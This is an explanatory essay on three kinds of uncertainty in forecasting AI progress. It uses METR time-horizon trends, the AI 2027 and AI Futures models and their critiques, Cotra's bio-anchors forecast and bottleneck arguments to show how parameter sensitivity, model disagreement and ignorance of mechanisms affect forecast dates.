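# Three kinds of uncertainty in forecasting AI progress

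## What are the three kinds of unpredictability in AI forecasting?

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies and investors plan around these estimates, which vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, describes the range early that year. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central dates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for a related milestone, machines that outperform people at every task. Some heads of leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

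Part of this spread comes from wording. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with the same employer, training and data still arrive at very different dates, which definitions cannot explain. These people may share a forecasting model (a set of equations or rules that predicts something about AI from inputs such as computing power) but disagree about one number in it. They may use different models. Or nobody may understand the process well enough to build a trustworthy model.

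### What forecasters forecast

Inputs, such as how much computing power developers will buy and how much money they will spend, are the easiest to forecast because people can count them and hardware economics keeps them fairly regular. Test results are harder to forecast, and milestones such as AGI are harder still because they combine many abilities and often involve a good deal of interpretation. Forecasters also try to predict the speed of AI research itself. The key quantity for this is AI research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves.

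Forecasts of test results often rest on the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked on them, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

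A single test can track AI progress for only a limited time, because AI systems reach the top of most tests within one to three years. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges results from 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI system together. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from that December, scores about 155.

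Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage, when a language model learns by predicting text. It measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure in another form. A model that typically gives the right next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and model size. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues made this pattern, a power law, well known, and the podcast CoRecursive shows the paper's curves.

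### A forecasting model in miniature

Take the question "when will AI do a work-year of programming unaided?" A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so one way to make the question precise is to ask when the 50% time horizon will reach 2,000 hours. The simplest forecasting model holds that the horizon doubles at a steady pace. If $H$ is the horizon today and $d$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = d \times \log_2(2000 / H)$$

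Suppose $H$ was 16 hours in May 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. The doubling time $d$ is a parameter, a number the forecaster must estimate or guess to get a date from the model. If $d$ is five months, $H$ reaches 2,000 hours after 35 months, in April 2029.

A careful forecaster will not be sure of the five months. She might spread her belief over several values, and the model then converts each into a date:

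| Doubling time | Her probability | Date of the work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | February 2028 |
| 4 months | 20% | September 2028 |
| 5 months | 40% | April 2029 |
| 6 months | 20% | November 2029 |
| 7 months | 10% | June 2030 |

The probabilities and dates form a probability distribution. Its median is April 2029, the date at which the running total of probability passes one half. The 80% interval runs from September 2028 to November 2029, leaving out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. People often quote only the median, which doesn't show whether the forecaster's interval spans one year or thirty.

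### One question, three ways of not knowing

*Sensitivity within a model* occurs when forecasters accept the model, but small changes in its parameters or starting data move the forecast date a great deal. For example, METR long estimated the doubling time $d$ at seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used METR's enlarged set of measurements from early 2026 to estimate growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Time horizons reach a work-year in June 2030 with the first estimate and in June 2028 with the second.

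The starting value is uncertain too, because a time horizon is the output of a statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, and those of older systems by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the work-year horizon by roughly two months at the slower pace. That delay is small, but METR has also warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a starting value that was wrong by a factor of two would add or remove a full doubling. Larger models, such as the AI Futures Model, which simulates when AI will automate coding and research, have many more uncertain inputs.

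*Disagreement between models* occurs when forecasters accept the same measurements, including the doubling time, but predict different dates. A forecaster who rejects the extrapolated date can cite METR's caution that its tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Scaling extrapolation continues measured trends, so a forecaster who uses it expects AI to lag on messy work but improve at the same pace. A forecaster who holds the bottleneck view expects the scarcest input or the hardest remaining task to set the pace of progress, however fast the rest improves. Suppose the hard part of a work-year is finding out what the program ought to do, AI can handle 16 hours' worth of this today, and this ability doubles only every two years. The seven doublings needed to reach a work-year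 would then take 14 years, putting the date at 2040. A better estimate of METR's doubling time would not settle the disagreement, because the two forecasters already agree on it.

A forecaster can hedge between them by giving the table above a weight of 70% and the 2040 forecast a weight of 30%. The median then moves only from April to November 2029, but the upper end of the 80% interval moves from November 2029 to 2040. An interval computed within a single model leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right, so it can look narrow even when the model is wrong.

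*Ignorance of mechanisms* means that no available model describes the process well enough for anyone to trust its probabilities. Both forecasters above assume that they know what sort of process they are watching, which the evidence on why progress sped up gives some reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that several changes came within the same few months as the speed-up: developers let AI systems use more computing power while answering, they relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), and the systems began to write out their reasoning. The effects of these changes are therefore hard to separate using the trend data. One of Epoch AI's four metrics, built on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not aimed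 at that kind of setting.

The forecast date depends on what is driving the faster growth. The forum post that found tenfold yearly growth also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. That prediction is sensible if reinforcement learning drives the faster growth, but if something else does, the stated reason for expecting a slowdown disappears, and so does any reason for confidence in the 3.6-month doubling time. The forecaster can still write down a probability for 2028, but she has little to check it against.

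### Where the distinctions come from

Economists and policy analysts worked on this problem long before anyone forecast AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the odds of a fair die without throwing it, and they can find the odds that a building will burn by counting fires among similar buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has only an estimate, because his situation is too unusual for there to be similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

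The doubling time of the time horizon is closer to Knight's example of the fires, because METR has measured many AI systems over several years. The arrival of AI that can do a work-year of programming is closer to his example of the factory. The difference is one of degree, since Knight held that the types shade into one another and that almost every judgement has some basis for comparison. He also recognized that the manufacturer will put a number on his confidence anyway and act on it. He granted that someone facing a single isolated decision behaves the same way whether or not the odds are measurable. But he objected that such a number has the form of a probability without the counted cases that would make it objective. As a partial remedy, he allowed counting the same person's past judgements, which is roughly how people now score forecasters.

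Knight's division leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who use computer simulations to advise governments, includes it. The paper separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its structure. Under structural uncertainty, several formulations might each be plausible, or none of the available ones might be adequate. The first case corresponds to disagreement between models, and the second to ignorance of mechanisms.

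Walker and colleagues also ranked uncertainty by depth. Under "statistical uncertainty", an analyst can state probabilities. Under "scenario uncertainty", she can list possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each is, because the mechanisms behind them are poorly understood. Under "recognised ignorance", even the basis for a list is weak. They warned that anyone who reports only statistical uncertainty is assuming that the model is a reasonably good description and that past data resemble the future. A more elaborate model does not necessarily help. A simple model may miss how the world works, but one with many parameters may fit past data well and still give less certain forecasts, because its parameters are so loosely determined. Debate over the terms continued, and Norton and Brown (2006) published comments on the scheme three years later in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty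 be defined?*

"Deep uncertainty" is the phrase that policy analysts now use most. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied it to decisions for which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, its probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. This definition covers both ignorance and disagreement, which suits a decision-maker who must act in either case. A forecaster has reason to separate the two, because two people who disagree may each have a good model, and one of them may be right.

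The most extreme kind of unpredictability involves events that nobody has thought of. Even Knight's uncertainty assumes a list of possible events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that some possible disasters from the most advanced AI are missing from any such list, so nobody can assign them probabilities. This problem affects a forecast of "what AI will change by 2035", but not the work-year question, which names its event.

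None of these works sorts AI forecasts into sensitivity, disagreement and ignorance. The sorting borrows from all of them.

### Why the sorting matters

Walker and colleagues argued that such classifications help a team decide early whether to work on better parameter estimates, a better model or better inputs. For the work-year question, if the uncertainty comes from sensitivity within a model, more data of the same sort will help, and METR needs more long tasks. It had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026) before the 16-hour warning.

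If the uncertainty comes from disagreement between models, more points on the same curve may not help, because both models predict those points. It is more useful to measure something on which their near-term predictions differ, such as whether success on messy, loosely specified projects rises as fast as success on METR's tidy ones. Neither remedy is sure to work when forecasters don't know the mechanisms. Research may uncover the mechanism, but it may also make forecasters less certain, since, as Walker and colleagues point out, new knowledge about a complex process can reveal complications that nobody had suspected.

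Human choices are a separate source of unpredictability. A law, a pause agreed between laboratories or a cut in funding could move the date of the work-year by years, even if everyone had the right model and the right doubling time. Lempert and colleagues treat the influence of future people's decisions as a defining feature of the long term. Most AI forecasts assume one course of action, usually that development carries on much as before, and their dates hold only on that condition. Sarma and colleagues would have forecasters state the condition openly and give a date for each policy that a government might adopt.

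## How much can a forecast move when only one model's parameters change?

In the work-year example, the time horizon must double seven times to go from 16 hours to about 2,000. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months.

Now add one more parameter: the ratio $r$ between the length of each doubling and the length of the one before it. A ratio of 1 gives steady exponential growth. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

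$$T_n = d + dr + dr^2 + \dots + dr^{n-1} = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With $r = 1.1$, each takes 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | 7 doublings (about 2,000 hours) | 14 doublings (about 260,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 31 months |
| the same time | 28 months | 56 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 112 months |

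The right-hand column ends at a time horizon of about 130 working years. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, has put the requirement for fully automated coding near that length.

The forecasts span 17 months at seven doublings and 81 months at fourteen, almost five times as much, because the 10% change compounds. The fourteenth doubling takes one month in the shrinking version and almost fourteen in the stretching version. An error in $d$ has a smaller effect. If the doubling time is constant and somewhere between three and five months, the forecasts span 14 months at seven doublings and 28 months at fourteen, so the span grows only in proportion to the number of doublings.

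Early data give only a rough estimate of $r$. The first two doublings finish after 7.6, 8 or 8.4 months, depending on which row of the table is correct, and no one can date a doubling to within two weeks.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

When $r$ is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. As the number of doublings grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches $d/(1-r)$. With a first doubling of four months and $r = 0.9$, that limit is 40 months. The first fourteen doublings take about 31 months, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining nine.

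The date of infinity is far more sensitive to $r$ than the date of the work-year. Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the work-year from 21 months to 24 and infinity from 40 months to 80. At $r = 0.99$, the work-year arrives after 27 months and infinity after 400, and at $r = 1$ infinity never arrives.

### How well does anyone know the starting point?

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported. The interval spans about 2.7 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one work-year 32 months after the test if the lower end is right, or 21 months after if the upper end is right.

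Intervals this wide are normal. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), explains why the intervals are so wide. METR's collection has few very long tasks, and for many of those METR has only a guess at how long a person would need. The best AI systems also now solve most of the collection, so the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of hard tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were still warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*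 that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Under steady growth, a wrong starting point shifts every later date by the same amount. Errors in the pace matter more for distant dates, and the evidence on pace is better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

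That reanalysis kept METR's tasks, but changing the tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the likely reason is that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over seven doublings, the shorter estimate moves a forecast four and a half months earlier, even though no AI system changed.

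### AI 2027 and the shrinking doublings

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a ratio of 0.9, played a large part in *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which an AI company has superhuman programmers by early 2027. One of the timelines models behind it started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave about 45% of its weight to a version with this assumption.

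In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and pointed out that this version reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months wherever it starts, because $d/(1-r)$ contains neither the starting horizon nor the target. A reader who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a distribution that peaked in 2026. The forecasters had put no uncertainty on either the 15 minutes or the 10%, although the 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model.

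titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data about equally well. By 2030 one of them gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve: the left side of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR prefers a plain exponential, which fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that runs to infinity. titotal's conclusion was that eleven data points cannot support a model with six or more parameters, and that nobody should make life decisions on the basis of this one.

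The AI Futures Project liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the same data but rejected the main point. On the nanosecond test, it replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That would shift the whole curve to the right instead of leaving its end fixed. This seems a fair answer, but it implies that $d$ and the starting horizon depend on each other, whereas the code treated them as independent inputs.

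The project also said it should have given more weight to shrinking doubling times, for two reasons. One is that an AI which beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI gets there with a finite amount of progress, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal found an infinite horizon senseless, since a person given unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. Much of this disagreement is about what a time horizon is. Lifland and his colleagues measure AI against what people manage, so for them an infinite horizon only means "better than people at every length". Someone who thinks of a horizon as the intrinsic difficulty of a task will find it strange.

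The other reason is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has mastered month-long projects should need little more to do year-long ones. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A later paper by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So doublings can differ in difficulty, as the AI Futures Project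 supposes, but the easier ones that Fithian found are at short lengths. The project's argument depends on lengths of weeks and months, where METR has almost no tasks.

titotal also found an outright mistake. The model assumed that AI already sped up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 and that superhuman programmers would speed it up 8.5 times, and it filled in the values between. Halfway along, the code gave 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed (0.1 and 7.5) and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The correction moved his median about nine months later. Together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few by the project itself, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid both critics $500. Its defence of publishing at all was that the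 alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition, and that people cannot avoid betting on a date. Someone who enrols in law school without thinking about AI has assumed that it will not upend the profession before the degree pays off.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The simulation runs through three stages.

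The first stage automates coding. The model converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, and extends it until the time horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks a fully automated coder needs. This gives the effective compute at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. Before then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, tied at one end to an estimate of how much AI helps today. Tasks substitute for one another only weakly, so those that still need people hold back the rest. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour has the effect of about ten times as much. The model calculates how much research gets done from this labour and the computing power available for experiments. More research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so automates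 more coding.

In the second stage, AI acquires research judgement, which the project calls "taste": choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as valuable as a median one. AI's taste moves up this human range as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher it overtakes. This has little effect at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.

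In the third stage AI improves itself. Whether this speeds up or fades depends on two rates: how quickly good ideas get harder to find ($\beta$), and how much taste improves with each doubling of effective compute ($m$). If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take

$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. This $b$ does the same work as $r$ in the work-year example. With the project's median values it is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and self-improvement by taste alone loses steam, though growing computing power keeps progress going. In 38% of simulated runs $b$ comes out below 1 and the doublings get shorter.

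The runs come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each parameter from the forecaster's range and works out the resulting history. The forecast is the spread of dates across all the runs. With Lifland's ranges, the median date for the automation of coding was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 by hand, mostly to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model, and his final 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The project acknowledges that only some of the ranges are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

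With median parameters and shrinking doubling times, the *AI 2027* model put superhuman coders in January 2027. The later AI Futures Model put them in December 2031. Lifland attributed about one year of the difference to revised parameters, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in the equations. Two of those three came from a smaller effect of early automation on research speed, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns, and one from treating computing power for experiments as a limited input. A sensitivity analysis of the old model could not have revealed the effect of the new equations, which made up most of the difference.

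### One parameter, twenty-one years

Even so, changing the parameters can move the new model's dates a long way. The parameter with the largest effect is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which works like $r$ but applies to the effective compute, rather than the months, that each doubling of the time horizon requires. The project's median for it is 0.92. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing this factor alone could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

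Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, ran a milder version of the test on his own settings. He got automated coding in 2029 with shrinking doubling times and in 2034 with steady ones. When he kept the doubling time steady but shortened it to about four months, which is typical of recent AI systems, the date moved earlier, to 2030. Changes to two parameters can therefore offset each other, so quite different settings can lead to the same date. In another test by the project, a factor of 0.99 gave January 2040 and a present doubling time of 9.5 months gave December 2039.

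The factor also affects how long the model takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence, though it plays no direct part in that stage. Kwa noticed that the stage took 2.7 years with the factor at 0.90 and more than four years at 1.00. The project attributed this to slower growth in computing power, which it expects in the later years to which a higher factor delays automated coding.

Kwa thinks time horizons are too loosely defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely, so he does not endorse a forecast that depends so heavily on it. It's hard to say what a three-year horizon would mean, for instance whether the AI would get as much feedback from a manager over those years as a person would. The range from 2028 to 2049 accurately reflects how little anyone knows only if time horizons are the best way to make the forecast, and Kwa tried a different one.

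### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it makes no use of time horizons. It consists of two equations. The first gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{C^{\zeta}}{S^{\beta}}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency and $S'$ its improvement per unit of time, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power, and $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The second equation gives that share:

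$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{hac}/(CS)\right)^{v}}$$

$E_{hac}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. As effective compute $CS$ grows, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 without reaching it.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI handles half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. The exponent $\alpha$ limits how much this extra labour raises research output. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 50 but research output by only about 2.2. The exponent $\zeta$ similarly limits the gain from more computing power.

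The difficulty exponent $\beta$, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1, counteracts all of this. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, the same research effort improves it at a percentage rate about 8 times slower if $\beta$ is 0.3, and 1,000 times slower if $\beta$ is 1.

The second equation turns progress into automation, and $v$ sets how readily progress does so. Going from automating half the tasks to automating 99% of them takes roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and a more than 200-million-fold increase at the slow end. In Kwa's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software 5-fold at the start of 2026, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase would take less than three years at the fast end and seven and a half at the slow end. In the model the pace changes, because automation speeds up research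 while $\beta$ slows it down.

Kwa drew the parameters at random from their ranges, as the AI Futures Project does. The median run passed 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and most runs had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. In a check that varied one parameter at a time, $\beta$ and $v$ delayed the date most. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9 moved the date only to 2034, and the slowness of automation ($1/v$) had to exceed 3.6 to push it into 2036. Getting beyond 2036 would therefore take high values of both $\beta$ and $1/v$. The split between labour and computing power hardly mattered, since both grow quickly.

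From this Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The simplified model is deliberately cautious in leaving out shrinking doublings, complete automation and any separate gain from superhuman research taste. Its forecast is still the early 2030s, which is evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on those pieces. This is much weaker evidence for the assumptions the two models share. Both use the same equation for software progress, and in both, automation rises along an S-shaped curve in effective compute and computing power keeps growing quickly for several more years. The parameter ranges are also "basically educated guesses", in Kwa's words, partly taken from other timelines models. Each range has a hard edge, and no run could have automation slower than 4.2 on Kwa's scale, so the result is narrow partly because the ranges are narrow. Kwa also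 couldn't test the model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Kwa went further and predicted that any reasonable timelines model will give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. People who hold the bottleneck view would answer that they are forecasting such a wall.

### Is this chaos?

A forecast date that jumps by two decades when one number changes isn't chaotic in the strict sense, though it can look like chaos, the property that makes long-range weather forecasts fail. Jeffrey Heninger's pinball example, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows what chaos involves.

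Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance apart, they strike a disk's curved surface at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles. By the time they have crossed the gap of length $L$ to the next disk, they are at least $2L/R$ times as far apart, where $R$ is the radius, so the distance between them grows at least 5 times with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$ to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so one ball can hit dead centre while the other misses. No player can aim more finely than an atom's width, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict more than about 12 bounces, even though the rules are completely known and simple enough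 to trace the path with a ruler and compass.

In pinball, the motion magnifies any error in the ball's position at every step, so measuring ten times more precisely lets you predict fewer than two extra bounces. In the work-year example, the corresponding error is a wrong starting horizon, which steady growth does not magnify in this way. If the horizon is really 8 hours instead of 16, it is one doubling behind today and will still be one doubling behind in ten years, so the date is only four months later.

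The large errors come from the parameters, which stay fixed for the whole run. If the doubling time is constant, halving the uncertainty about it also halves the spread of dates. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the dates are more sensitive to the parameters, but they still change smoothly rather than chaotically. Someone who knew $r$ and $d$ exactly could calculate the month in which the curve goes to infinity.

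Feedback magnifies differences between runs of a model. In the AI Futures Model, a run that automates coding sooner gets better software sooner and pulls further ahead. It mostly goes through the same events as a slower run, but earlier and faster. The exception is the threshold in the third stage, where a small change in $\beta$ or $m$ can decide whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation. The behaviour differs in kind on either side of the threshold, but it is predictable if we know which side a run is on.

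AI progress might still have chaotic parts, such as which researcher happens to have an idea first, but none of these models represents them. The models give a wide range of dates because the parameters that matter most describe tasks longer than anyone has measured and levels of automation that nobody has yet seen. Unlike the permanent limit in pinball, this range could be narrowed by better measurements, provided that METR or someone else can build long enough tests.

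## Why do scaling models and bottleneck models forecast different futures?

Longer tests would do less to settle arguments between forecasters who put the same measurements into different models. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated their forecasts in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation from March 2025. Barnett thought Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch AI and that his own were close to the shortest. Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

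### Racing towards a target

The simplest scaling model draws a line through test results and extends it, as the work-year example did. New results can move its forecast dates quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a few months of new results. The model's main weakness is that someone has to decide which score is high enough.

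In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra guessed how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology. One was with the human brain. The largest was with all the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history, which came to about $10^{45}$ arithmetic operations. She gave each guess a weight, estimated how fast developers' effective compute was growing, and worked out when they would have enough. Her median forecast was 2050.

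GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, and the target was roughly twelve powers of ten higher. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve powers of ten takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

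Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing power. Most of her error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she had assumed. Her main evidence was a single paper, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. She had warned that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

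Cotra's critics had mostly focused on things other than algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field of AI alignment, expected some new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, and Alexander judges that this hasn't happened. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, but mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her main reason was that she had come to think AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could then help to develop everything else.

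Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built that feedback into a model in 2023. He kept Cotra's comparison of the compute available with the compute required, but in his model, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up work on chips and algorithms well before it can do everything. An important parameter is how much effective compute must grow between partial and full automation. Davidson's central estimate is 100-fold to take AI from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100%. For a given difficulty of full automation, a larger gap brings the date earlier, because AI starts helping sooner. Readers can try other values in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's own values gave full automation of the economy in about 2040.

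In 2025 John Crox replaced two of the model's inputs in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. He first raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements, which moved the forecast date of full automation to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated requirement for full automation from $10^{36}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{32}$. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The larger shift therefore came from the 2.5% assumption, a judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence. He also ran scenarios in which spending slows down, which gave a mean date of 2030. His aggressive scenario gave 2026, but the economy is nowhere near full automation as that year ends.

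Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects this kind of model to a standard model of the economy. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and research, which add to effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. With median settings, the model forecasts AGI in 2034. But the extra cost of building factories quickly, energy shortages, and imperfect substitution between tasks can slow growth. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land. Tightening all of these constraints turns GATE into a bottleneck model with the same equations.

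### Five things that could run short

People who hold the bottleneck view have several separate reasons for it, and a forecaster can accept one without the others.

*Computing power for experiments* limits AI research most directly. New training methods need test runs, and a laboratory with a million AI researchers but no more chips cannot test a million times as many ideas. Some improvements may also appear only in larger systems, so finding them would require ever larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, rejects the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up while growth in training compute had not. He still finds it plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

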